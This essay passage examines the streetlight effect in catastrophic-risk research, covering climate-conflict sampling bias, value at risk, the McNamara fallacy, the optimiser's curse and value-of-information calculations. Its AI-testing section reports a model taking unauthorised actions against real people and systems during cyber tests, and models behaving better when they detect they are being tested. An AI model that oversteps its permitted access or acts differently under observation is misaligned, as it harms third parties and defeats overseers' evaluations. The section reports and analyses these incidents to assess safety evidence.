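Research on whether climate change causes war has a similar problem. In 2018 Courtland Adams and three co-authors counted how often this research mentioned each country, and found that Kenya and Sudan were mentioned most. Former British colonies got more attention than other countries, and places with more than 1,000 battle deaths since 1989 got almost three times as much as places with fewer. The researchers also used two rankings of climate danger to list 20 especially threatened countries. The literature did not discuss 11 of them, including Haiti, Yemen and the Philippines. The researchers concluded that the literature exaggerates the link between climate and conflict.

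The political scientist Cullen Hendrix reviewed the study before publication and found most of its evidence compelling. In *The Sophomore Curse*, he gives ordinary reasons for the focus on former British colonies. Researchers prefer to work where they speak the language, the government leaves them alone and they are reasonably safe. Even if each study is sound, we may learn little about the rest of the world from all of them together.

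A different problem is that focusing on countries at war selects cases by their outcome, much like judging forecasters only by the disasters that happened. Hendrix compares it to looking for the causes of a disease by studying only people who have it. Researchers who study only countries at war can't learn what prevents violence in countries that suffer a severe drought and stay peaceful. Hendrix thinks this is less of a problem for statistical studies, which usually include times and places without conflict.

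Levy (2018), in *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*, accepts that there is some bias in which countries are studied, but calls it circular to conclude that this bias exaggerates the link between climate and conflict. Nobody knows what research on the neglected countries would find, and it might make the link look stronger. Levy is right, because knowing that a sample is unrepresentative does not tell us which way the error goes.

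*Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research* (Hendrix and Poinsatte, 2019) used a broader measure of attention, based on Google Scholar searches of leading journals. It found that countries under more climate stress did get more attention, and that the evidence of a focus on countries at war was weaker. But the lamp-post effect was even stronger than Adams et al. had reported. Researchers favoured former British colonies and countries that already drew wide interest, as measured partly by their number of UNESCO World Heritage Sites.

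That last measure is debatable, because a famous temple doesn't make it any easier to study drought or war nearby. It may show that scholars go where other scholars are interested, which is more like the attention given to familiar genes than an effect of easy access. But the two studies agree about former British colonies, where the explanation based on language and access is convincing.

### How large is the effect in research on catastrophes?

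None of these studies measures the lamp-post effect in research on rare catastrophes. The closest case is the early research on COVID-19. Surveys of the whole genome had identified human genes that probably mattered to the disease, but *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that scientists had ignored those that weren't well studied before the pandemic. It was too early to know how important the ignored genes were, or whether scientists would return to them. The study also concerns research during a catastrophe, not attempts to estimate the chance of one beforehand.

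A simple count of what researchers study can mislead. *Streetlight Effect in PubPeer Comments* examined a website where scientists criticise published papers, and found that journals anyone can read for free were 33% more common there than in the literature as a whole. This apparent lamp-post effect disappeared once the researchers normalised the data. Similarly, finding many papers on ordinary floods and very few on the collapse of a national power grid would not by itself show that researchers had chosen their topics badly.

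Measuring the lamp-post effect requires an independent estimate of where research is most needed. Surveys of the whole genome provide one for genes, and rankings of climate danger provide a rougher one for countries. For catastrophes, one would need to know how likely each danger is and how much research could reduce it, but nobody can check those probabilities. Someone who thinks engineered pandemics are a hundred times as dangerous as asteroids may see neglect in a division of research effort that someone else finds sensible.

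There are two reasons to suspect that the effect is large. First, everyone would benefit from a better understanding of global catastrophes, so the temptation to leave the work to others should be strong. Second, researchers lack the feedback that the drunk gets. He can see that his keys aren't under the lamp, so one failed search is enough to make him look elsewhere. An analyst who studies local power cuts to understand national blackouts may never get such a clear sign that they should study something else.

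## How does measuring what is easy distort the assessment of catastrophic risk?

A government may ask an analyst who has spent years studying local power cuts for the overall chance of a national blackout. The analyst then has to decide what number to use for causes that nobody has measured.

### Entering zero for what nobody has measured

Suppose storms have a 0.1% chance of causing a national blackout each year, equipment failures have a 0.05% chance, and cyber attacks have never caused one. An analyst who adds up only the causes with data gets 0.15%. This treats the chance of a blackout from a cyber attack as zero, which hardly anyone believes. A rough guess of 0.01% to 1% for cyber attacks would put the total between 0.16% and 1.15%, so they could account for most of the risk.

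Something similar happened with forecasts of sea level. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. Glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had begun to flow into the sea faster, but scientists couldn't yet model whether they would speed up further, so the projection left out that possibility. The IPCC said so, and warned that larger rises were possible and that faster flow might add 10 to 20 cm to the upper figures. In 2013 it raised the range to 26–82 cm, for slightly different dates and scenarios, mainly because it could model ice on land better.

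Leaving out the acceleration was defensible in a scientific review. But a town deciding how high to build its sea wall needed some guess about the ice, and assuming no acceleration was a poor guess.

### Value at risk

A measurement can be accurate and still miss the danger. Before 2008, banks relied heavily on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank should exceed on only a small share of days. If *L* is the day's loss, the 99% VaR is the smallest amount *v* for which

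P(*L* > *v*) ≤ 1%.

A bank with a VaR of $50 million should expect to lose more than that on two or three of the about 250 trading days in a year. JPMorgan published its method for calculating VaR in 1994, and international rules soon let large banks use such models to work out how much capital to hold against trading losses.

VaR doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are. Suppose a trader sells disaster insurance, collecting $1 million every day and paying out $1 billion on one day in 200, at random. The trader loses $4 million a day on average. But the chance of a loss on any given day is only 0.5%, so the one-day 99% VaR is minus $1 million, the same as if the trader were certain to make $1 million every day.

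Suppose the trader instead sells ten smaller contracts on unrelated disasters, each with the same chance of a payout but a tenth of the premium and cost. The chance of at least one payout is 4.9%, so the VaR jumps to $99 million, even though a billion-dollar loss has become practically impossible. A bank that limits its traders' VaR might therefore forbid the safer business and allow the more dangerous one.

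The Swiss bank UBS lost $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007 and explained why in a report to shareholders the next year. A large share of the losses came from the supposedly safest slices of bundled mortgage debt. These had the top credit rating, so the bank's model estimated their risk from five years of prices for securities with that rating. Those prices had barely moved, so the slices added little to the bank's value at risk (VaR). The bank treated some of them as fully hedged after buying protection against only the first few per cent of losses.

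VaR is a reasonable measure of losses on ordinary bad days, and it lets a bank compare a currency desk with a bond desk. Regulators knew that worse days would come, so they made banks multiply the figure by at least three. But multiplying doesn't help when the model's risk estimate is close to zero.

After the crisis, regulators agreed to replace VaR with the expected shortfall, which, unlike VaR, depends on the size of the worst losses. For the trader with the single large contract, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days is $199 million. But the bank has to estimate the expected shortfall from past trading, and a year of trading has a 29% chance of containing no payout. The expected shortfall estimated from such a year would look as harmless as the VaR.

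### When the measure becomes the aim

People can also start to pursue a measurement for its own sake. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wanted numbers that would show whether the United States was winning in Vietnam. The war had no steady front line to track, so the army counted enemy dead. In 1972 the pollster Daniel Yankelovich described what is now called the McNamara fallacy. People first measure what is easy to measure. They ignore everything else or give it an arbitrary value, then presume it is unimportant, and finally say it doesn't exist.

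The army judged officers partly by their body counts, so they had a reason to inflate the counts. One division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons in a Mekong Delta operation that began in December 1968, after McNamara had left office. An army inspector later concluded that 5,000 to 7,000 civilians may have died. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed generals who had served in Vietnam, only 2% considered the body count a valid measure of progress, and 61% said units often inflated it.

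Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, under which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. But even an accurately measured target can draw attention away from the risk of a catastrophe. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The refinery's personal injury rate had been improving, and an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken such improvements for evidence that its processes were safe. Better handrails and boots prevent falls without making an explosion less likely.

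### Testing AI systems

AI developers test their systems for safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found all of these distortions in some form. 170 benchmarks tested only for known kinds of failure, such as giving in to a fixed list of manipulative prompts. Only two tested for failures that nobody had anticipated, and only 72 stated which risks they left out.

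Most of the benchmarks (166) relied mainly on pass or fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A pass rate also doesn't measure the amount of harm, which depends partly on how often people make dangerous requests. Suppose two chatbots each comply with 2% of dangerous requests. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous on the first service and one in 10,000 on the second, the second will give ten times as many dangerous answers per million requests. Yu and colleagues show that similar scores can hide differences of about this size.

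Counting benchmarks is itself a crude measure, because one open-ended search for new failures may take more work and reveal more than fifty lists of prompts. Developers also use evidence beyond the published tests, so the review is a better guide to those tests than to everything a company knows.

*The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a talk by the philosopher Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, criticises tests that ask a language model what it values or what it would do in an imaginary situation. These tests are easy to run, but the greater danger comes from agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act. Compared with a model answering a questionnaire, an agent receives different inputs, has different actions available, and can see the results of what it does. The tests also rely on the model to predict its own behaviour correctly and report it honestly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum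 concludes that the answers are unlikely to represent how agents behave.

A 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute shows how much a model's answers can differ from its actions. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

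This was one model in one unusual setting, and it doesn't show that questionnaires are useless. A model that endorses an attack when asked deserves a closer look. But a good answer is weak evidence of good behaviour until someone has checked how well answers match behaviour, which requires watching agents act.

People who monitor AI agents again have to decide where to look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the company had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case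 as serious, but few people who study catastrophes have an archive like that to go back to.

### What a test can establish

Testing is useful because it can put a lower limit on what a system can do. If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task. But failure doesn't show that it can't, since the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time, or it may have held back.

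METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, had this problem when it tested Mythos 5. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate major research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of its mistakes on a more open-ended task and partly because of information from Anthropic.

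Tests of behaviour have the same asymmetry. Nine bad runs out of 43 prove that a model can misbehave in the tested setting. If there had been no bad runs, the true rate could still have been as high as about 7% by the rule of three, and that limit would apply only to situations like the one tested.

Upper limits on AI capabilities are becoming harder to set. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Even a good measurement can be misread. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take humans. In January, METR (2026) published a warning from one of the measure's main authors that people overstate its precision and confuse it with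 how long AI systems can work on their own.

These limits matter for judging whole safety cases. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that undetected severe misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

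In October, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. As a best guess, they agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

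A safety case that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. It also requires an upper limit on those capabilities, which is the hardest thing for tests to establish. So METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 gives little reassurance about those of 2027.

An earlier review, METR (2026), had a similar result when it examined Anthropic's February case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no", a small example of entering zero for missing data. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

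Models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. METR (2026) gave this as its main disagreement with an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August report. In a refinery, workers may report fewer injuries when their bonuses depend on low injury counts, but an inspection doesn't change the condition of the pipes.

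### Harms that build up slowly

A break-in leaves a transcript that investigators can read. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that other harms from AI may develop through years of ordinary use and leave much less to inspect. Their example is someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic reply may be acceptable on its own, but together they make the person less willing to consider other explanations.

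A reviewer can copy a dangerous answer and examine it, but a gradual loss of independent judgement may leave "no equally clear artifact". The cause of a gradual harm is also hard to establish. A person may use a chatbot more because they are lonely, or become lonelier because they use it. Researchers also have to choose what to measure, for how long and against what baseline. An average over all users can hide a group that is doing badly.

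Li and colleagues argue that researchers should look for these harms, but they don't claim the harms are already widespread, and they mention studies in which people felt less lonely shortly after using AI companions. Slow harms are in one respect easier to study than extinction, because millions of people use chatbots and researchers can follow some of them for years. The difficulty is mostly that such studies take money and patience, and a safety team under pressure to release a model has little of either.

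### When missing evidence makes a danger look larger

Missing evidence doesn't always lead people to underestimate a danger. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that people who study threats to humanity's survival tend to worry most about those that are hardest to analyse. In *The Precipice* (2020), for example, Toby Ord rates misaligned AI and engineered pandemics as greater risks than nuclear war and climate change, while acknowledging that the case about AI is the most speculative in the book.

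Garfinkel's explanation begins with someone who hears a plausible argument that something could destroy humanity and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a major threat. If research could settle the question, the answer would have a 90% chance of being reassuring. Climate scientists have precise concepts, records of past temperatures and models that have been tested, so research can lower their estimates of the most extreme outcomes. People who worry about misaligned AI have had to rely more on analogies and abstract arguments, so their estimates tend to stay near their starting point.

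Suppose there are six threats, each with a 10% chance of being major, and research can determine whether five of them are. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five turn out to be minor. The sixth then ranks first at 10%, although it was initially no more likely to be major than the others.

Garfinkel doesn't think this makes the worry irrational, and compares it to choosing between two slot machines whose winnings the player can't see. Each machine has a 10% chance of always paying and a 90% chance of never paying. One has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer, and will probably learn that it never pays. The other has no markings. A player who learns that the first machine never pays should prefer the unmarked one, even though it probably never pays either.

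Several readers replied to Garfinkel. One thought that 10% was far too high a starting point. Many ideas provoke the reaction "maybe that could kill everyone", and this reader expected about 99% of them to end up with a chance of 1% or less. Even if the rest were certain to kill everyone, the starting estimate should be at most

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 2%.

Garfinkel answered that the 10% starting estimate applied only to the most plausible threats. An estimate of the risk from collapsing honeybee populations should start below 1%, but someone who heard experts warn about overpopulation in the 1960s could reasonably have started at around 10%.

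Another reader objected that a player with enough machines to choose from would eventually find one that certainly paid, and could forget about the unmarked one. Garfinkel agreed, but thought only a handful of threats were plausible enough at the start for the argument to apply. The same reader suggested a different explanation, that society stops activities once they are clearly dangerous, so only the uncertain ones are left to worry about.

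In a further reply, a reader disputed the idea that there is so little evidence about AI. The reader argued that we may not be able to show that a very powerful technology would cause extinction, but we can more easily forecast how powerful it will be, and that power alone might justify a starting estimate of extinction risk as high as 50%. AI's rapid progress since then has strengthened the argument about its power but done less to support the 50% estimate, because a powerful technology can be dangerous without having an even chance of killing everyone.

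### The optimiser's curse

Garfinkel's estimates can be reasonable even if most of them later fall. If further research has a 90% chance of lowering a 10% estimate to zero and a 10% chance of raising it to certainty, the expected estimate after the research is still 10%. The optimiser's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006, is a different problem, in which the highest estimate in a list is too high on average.

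Suppose several dangers each have a true chance of occurring of 1%, and an analyst's estimate of each chance is equally likely to be 0.5%, 1% or 1.5%. The errors are independent, and every estimate is right on average. But the analyst reports the danger with the highest estimate.

| Dangers compared | Chance that the highest estimate is too high | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1.00% |
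| 3 | 70% | 1.33% |
| 10 | 98% | 1.49% |

Choosing the highest of several estimates partly means choosing the one with the largest error. With three dangers, for example, the highest estimate is too high unless the analyst overestimates none of them, which has a chance of (2/3)³, or about 30%.

The curse also tends to push speculative dangers up the ranking, because their estimates vary more. Suppose that one well-studied danger and five speculative ones each have a true chance of 1%. The well-studied danger is always estimated correctly, but each speculative estimate is independently and equally likely to be ten times too low, correct or ten times too high. A speculative danger then ranks first, at 10%, in 87% of cases.

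The curse can affect even someone who estimates only the risk from AI, since people may be asking about AI because somebody else ranked it first. Agreement between groups would be better evidence that a ranking isn't just noise if the groups worked independently, but people who study existential risk read one another's work. If an analyst exaggerates every danger by the same factor, the ranking stays the same, so that error doesn't add to the curse.

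The remedy is to move each estimate towards what one believed beforehand, and to move uncertain estimates further. On a logarithmic scale, let μ be the earlier belief, with a standard deviation of *s*, and let *x* be the new estimate, with a typical error of *e*. If both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

μ + (*x* − μ) × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

Suppose an analyst starts by thinking that dangers of this kind have a chance of about 1 in 10,000, give or take a factor of ten, and then estimates the chance of one of them at 10%. The corrected figure is about 0.3% if such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, and 0.04% if they are typically wrong by a factor of 100. These figures are medians. The analyst should base decisions on the average over the remaining uncertainty, which is higher because the true chance could be much larger than the median. The averages are roughly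 1.2% and 0.3%, so the correction is much smaller than it looks from the medians.

The correction is only as reliable as the analyst's earlier belief. If the analyst had started at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the noisier estimate would have given a median of about 1.6%, forty times higher. Garfinkel notes that some people who worry about AI seem to start near 50% and wait for evidence to lower their estimate, while others start low and wait for evidence to raise it. When the evidence is this noisy, the two groups can study the same arguments and still disagree by a large factor.

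## How can one calculate which measurement is worth making?

A measurement is useful for a decision only if at least one of its possible results would change the choice. If one person puts the chance of a flood at 2% and another at 80%, but a flood wall is cheap enough to be worth building in either case, research that settled their disagreement wouldn't change what they build.

The value of information is how much better we expect a decision to turn out if we learn something before making it. *The value of perfect information for the problem* (Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano, 2024) traces the idea to a 1926 note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer defined the value of perfect information in 1961, and Ronald Howard called it the value of "clairvoyance" in 1966.

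### The formulas

Let *V*(*a*, *s*) be the value of taking action *a* when the true state of the world is *s*. Someone who has to choose now can only take the action that is best on average. Someone who will learn the state first can take the best action in each state. The difference is the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = Eₛ[maxₐ *V*(*a*, *s*)] − maxₐ Eₛ[*V*(*a*, *s*)].

Real measurements are seldom perfect. They give a result *x*, which is only evidence about *s*, so the person takes the action that is best on average given *x*. The gain from this is the expected value of sample information:

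EVSI = Eₓ[maxₐ E[*V*(*a*, *s*) | *x*]] − maxₐ Eₛ[*V*(*a*, *s*)].

*Beyond expected values* (Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues, 2023) gives both formulas. Neither value can be negative, because people can ignore what they learn. Imperfect information also can't be worth more than perfect information about the same thing.

The best measurement is the one with the highest value after subtracting its cost. *The Last Expectation* (2026) explains why finding it can take a lot of computing. Nobody knows the result in advance, so the analyst has to work out the best decision for every possible result. With two actions and two results, the calculation takes only a few lines.

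### A worked example

Suppose a town can pay 10 a year (in thousands of dollars, say) for protection that would prevent a flood loss of 1,000. The town is 90% sure that its river is safe, with a 0.1% chance of a flood each year. It gives the other 10% to the possibility that the river is dangerous, with a 5% chance each year. The overall chance of a flood is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059,

so going unprotected costs 5.9 a year on average. This is less than 10, so a town that wants the lowest average cost won't buy protection.

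Suppose a study could reveal whether the river is dangerous. The town would then buy protection only if it was, and the town's expected cost would fall to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The study is therefore worth 5.9 − 1.9 = 4.0 for a single year's decision.

The town might also be unsure whether protection costs 8 or 12. It could find out by asking for a quote, but the answer would be worth nothing, because protection is too expensive at either price while the expected loss is 5.9. Even if the town knew the type of river, the price wouldn't change its decision, because protection is worth buying at either price on a dangerous river and at neither price on a safe one.

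A more realistic study would sometimes give wrong results. Suppose geologists look for traces of ancient floods, and their test detects 80% of dangerous rivers and clears 90% of safe ones. If a river has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the chance of an alarm is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%.

- After an alarm, the chance that the river is dangerous rises to 0.08/0.17, or 47%. Going unprotected would cost 24.1 on average, so the town buys protection for 10.
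- After an all-clear, the chance falls to 2.4%. Going unprotected costs 2.2 on average, so the town doesn't buy protection.

The expected cost with the test is 0.17 × 10 + 0.83 × 2.2, or about 3.5, so the test is worth about 2.4. More than half of its alarms would be false, but it is still worth 60% as much as perfect information.

The town could instead wait and watch the river. One quiet year lowers the chance that the river is dangerous from 10% to 9.6%, and the town still doesn't buy protection. No number of quiet years could change that choice, because they can only make the town more confident in it. A flood would change it, but would cost the town 1,000. Quiet years would be useful to a town that started with a 30% chance of a dangerous river. It would buy protection at first, and could reasonably stop buying it after 13 years in which the river never rose to flood level.

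A study's result would also be useful for more than a year. Knowing the type of river would save the town 80 over twenty years if it would otherwise never reconsider, and about 53 if it would otherwise start buying protection after a first flood.

### Information is worth most when the choice is close

In this example, the town should buy protection if the chance of a dangerous river is above about 18%. The further its estimate is from this threshold, the less it should pay to learn more.

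| Chance that the river is dangerous | Best choice without information | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No protection | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10% | No protection | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 20% | Protection | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 50% | Protection | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| 90% | Protection | 0.9 | 0 |

If the initial chance is 1%, an alarm would raise it only to 7.5%, which is too low to justify protection, so the test is worthless on its own. But two such tests with independent errors would together be worth about 0.17, because two alarms would raise the chance to 39%. Someone who considered the tests separately would reject both.

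An extra test can also add more value than the one before it, although *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* notes that larger medical trials are worth more but often with diminishing returns. For the town that starts at 10%, a second independent test adds only about 0.1 to the value of the first, while a third adds 0.9. If the first two tests disagree, the chance of a dangerous river is about 16%, and the town narrowly decides against protection. A third test can change that decision.

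In *Information Gathering as a Strategy*, the engineer de Neufville suggests a shortcut, which is to compare a test's cost with the value of perfect information. That value is usually easy to calculate, and a test that costs more than half of it is probably not worth doing, because real tests are far from perfect. In an example about whether to wear a raincoat, perfect knowledge of the weather is worth 3.6 points, but a forecast that is right 70% of the time is worth only 0.74. De Neufville also warns that a full calculation relies on so many assumptions that it can't be accurate even if the mathematics is right.

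### Moving the estimate and moving the decision

Analysts more often use sensitivity analysis, which shows how much a model's result changes when its inputs change, but this can be a poor guide to what is worth measuring. Suppose the town's flood would cost either 500 or 1,500, with equal chances. Learning the true cost would change the expected yearly loss to either 2.95 or 8.85, a threefold difference. But both figures are below 10, so the information is worth nothing.

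Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, found the same thing when they studied where Switzerland should bury its nuclear waste. One criterion for choosing among three possible sites was the chance that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock is rising strongly affected that chance at every site. But Nördlich Lägern had the lowest chance whatever the rate, so learning the rate would not change the choice. Learning any of the other uncertain inputs would not change it either.

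The result applies only to choosing among these three sites by erosion alone, and the real selection used 13 criteria. The rate at which the rock is rising might matter a great deal if the question were whether the best site was safe enough. The value of a measurement depends on the options being compared, and a short list can make an important uncertainty look irrelevant.

Their other example is a proposed basin to hold back floods on the Danube in Bavaria. In a provisional model, the basin would cost €41.8 million and prevent an expected €48.5 million in damage, so it was worth building. Straub and colleagues compared the value of information with the first-order Sobol index, a common sensitivity measure that gives the share of a result's variance due to one input alone. The index was about seven times higher for indirect flood damage, such as lost business (0.34), than for errors in the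 recorded height of the dikes (0.05). But perfect information about indirect damage was worth roughly a thousand times more than perfect information about dike heights (€215,000 versus €200).

These values depended on how heavily the model discounted future benefits. At the original rate of 2% a year, the basin's expected net benefit was €6.8 million. At 1%, it rose to €27.7 million, and the value of learning about any single input fell to practically zero. The value of learning was highest at about 2.5%, where the basin's costs and benefits were equal. The Sobol indices stayed the same because they don't depend on how close the costs and benefits are.

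Some sensitivity analyses measure how likely an input is to change the decision. In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (1998), Felli and Hazen object that these analyses ignore how much the change would matter. Perfect information about the river has a 10% chance of changing the town's choice and would then save 40, so it is worth 4.0. A different fact might have a 50% chance of changing the choice but save only 1 if it did, so it would be worth 0.5.

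Felli and Hazen (*A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, 1999) re-examined a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment gave patients an expected 108 additional weeks of life, adjusted for quality. The original analysts had concluded that the choice of treatment was sensitive to five inputs. Felli and Hazen calculated that perfect information about any one of them was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks. The most valuable single input to know was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which was not among these five. The exact figures are uncertain because Felli and Hazen had to construct probability distributions from the ranges and comments in the original paper.

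### Applications in medicine and conservation

About 6% of patients in British general practice have a recorded penicillin allergy, and many of these records are wrong. Yang, Bestwick and colleagues (2025), in *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)*, used a trial with 811 patients to calculate whether the National Health Service should test patients who have such a record. With a year in full health valued at £20,000, testing had an expected net benefit of £806 per patient, but only a 48% chance of being worth its cost. The expected benefit was positive because the possible gains were larger than the possible losses.

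More information is valuable for a close decision like this one. Yang and colleagues estimated that a further trial with 1,267 patients would cost £2.4 million and avoid £19.6 million in losses from wrong decisions over ten years. Its results would be worth £249 per patient if it measured only clinical outcomes, and about twelve times as much, £3,097, if it also collected data on costs and quality of life.

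The £19.6 million seems to reflect only the clinical outcomes, since £249 for each of about 80,000 eligible patients comes to roughly £20 million. The original trial was designed mainly to measure whether antibiotic treatment failed, yet quality of life was the most valuable thing to learn about. The twelvefold difference may be too large, because the trial measured quality of life for only a year and the model assumed that any difference in it would last for five.

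In conservation, *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity* (Nicol, Brazill-Boast and colleagues, 2019) studied 20 threats to 976 species and ecological communities in New South Wales, Australia. Using current knowledge to choose which threats to manage would raise persistence, measured on a scale from 0 to 100%, by an average of 3.3 points per species. Removing the uncertainty about the effects of management would add another 9.3 points.

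Perfect information was worth most for frequent fires (14.8 points per species) and a plant disease (14.4 points), and generally least for invasive plants, which managers already understood fairly well. Nicol and colleagues also calculated the value of resolving only part of the uncertainty. Learning how a species would respond to management was worth about 6 points, and so was learning what would happen to it without management. Learning how well management would control a threat was worth almost nothing, because in their model management always reduced the threat at least as much as doing nothing did, so a more exact figure wouldn't change the choice.

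That result comes partly from the options they compared, managing a threat or doing nothing. Someone who could afford to manage only one of two threats might care a great deal about which one management would reduce more. The 9.3 points are also an upper limit, since no research programme will remove all the uncertainty. Nicol and colleagues say that the effects of fire are notoriously hard to study. The figures also rely on experts' statements of how uncertain they are, and the best candidates for research were species about whose future the experts could say almost nothing. An expert who overstates their uncertainty will make research look more valuable than it is.

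### Do people measure the wrong things?

The consultant Douglas Hubbard says that businesses routinely measure the least useful things, a pattern he calls the "measurement inversion". *How to Measure Anything*, an online summary of his book of the same name, quotes the evidence. By 1999, he had analysed about 20 large investments in information technology, each with 40 to 80 uncertain variables. The vast majority of the variables had an information value of zero. Clients had usually spent the most time on variables with little or no value, and had never measured those with high values.

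One of Hubbard's clients, a British insurance company, employed three or four full-time staff to measure the complexity of its software projects. Hubbard compared their estimates with the actual work on more than 300 projects and found that the estimates were, on average, no closer than the project managers' initial guesses. The company could have discovered this itself, since it had recorded both sets of estimates.

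Hubbard later saw the same pattern in 40 more projects, in fields such as military logistics and the environment. By 2014 the total had passed 80, according to Analytics' *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (2014), an article Hubbard co-wrote. The article says the inversion seems to affect every industry.

If this is right, it is a direct example of the lamp-post effect, with a calculation of what people should have studied instead. But the evidence is weak, because Hubbard is a consultant drawing on his own unpublished cases, and his firm sells the analysis that is supposed to solve the problem. Companies that hire such a firm may also be unusually bad at measurement or face unusually difficult decisions.

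Some inversion would appear even if the clients had chosen sensibly. When most variables are not worth measuring, someone who picks them at random will mostly measure useless ones. And if a company has measured something well for years, there is little left to learn about it, so measuring it further should have little value. *Value of information in natural resource management*, a study of pink-footed geese, makes the same point. Removing the remaining uncertainty would have improved the management of the geese only slightly. This was a reason not to add monitoring, but it did not show that managers could stop the monitoring they already did.

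The insurance company's case is better evidence than the general pattern, because the measurement in that case didn't improve the estimates at all. One could test the inversion more fairly by calculating the value of measuring each variable beforehand, for a sample of decisions that the consultant hadn't chosen.

Hubbard advises starting with the decision, calculating the value of learning about each variable, measuring the most valuable one a little, and then calculating again. This advice is useful even if the inversion is less common than claimed. Hubbard often aims to spend about 10% of the value of perfect information on a measurement, because a small first measurement can greatly change the value of the next.

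### When the measurement changes nothing

Akinlotan and colleagues criticise the usual calculation because an average can hide a large chance that a measurement will be useless. In one example, conservationists have 100 threatened frogs and are considering moving 50 of them to a new site. The total should grow to 135 if the site is free of disease and fall to 55 if it is not. With even odds, moving the frogs gives an average of 95, so it is better to leave them where they are.

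A test that detects disease at 73% of infected sites and clears 94% of healthy ones is worth 10.4 frogs on average. There is a 39.5% chance that it will find disease, in which case it is worth nothing, because the conservationists will do what they would have done without it. If it finds no disease, it is worth 17.2 frogs.

Reporting the chance that a measurement won't change the plan can help when the options differ a lot. Akinlotan and colleagues also compared trial releases of ten captive-bred turtles, meant to show the best age at which to release many more. A trial with five-year-olds would raise the expected chance of survival to age six by 3.4 percentage points and would have a 6.3% chance of making no difference to the plan, compared with 0.4 points and 66.4% for a trial with three-year-olds.

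For rare catastrophes, however, even the best measurements will usually leave the decision unchanged. The geologists' test has an 83% chance of doing so for the town, and perfect information has a 90% chance. Either can still be worth its price, but a town that insisted on a better than even chance of changing its decision would refuse both, even at a small fraction of their average value. If testing delays urgent action, as it can with endangered species, the analyst should add the harm from the delay to the price of the test.

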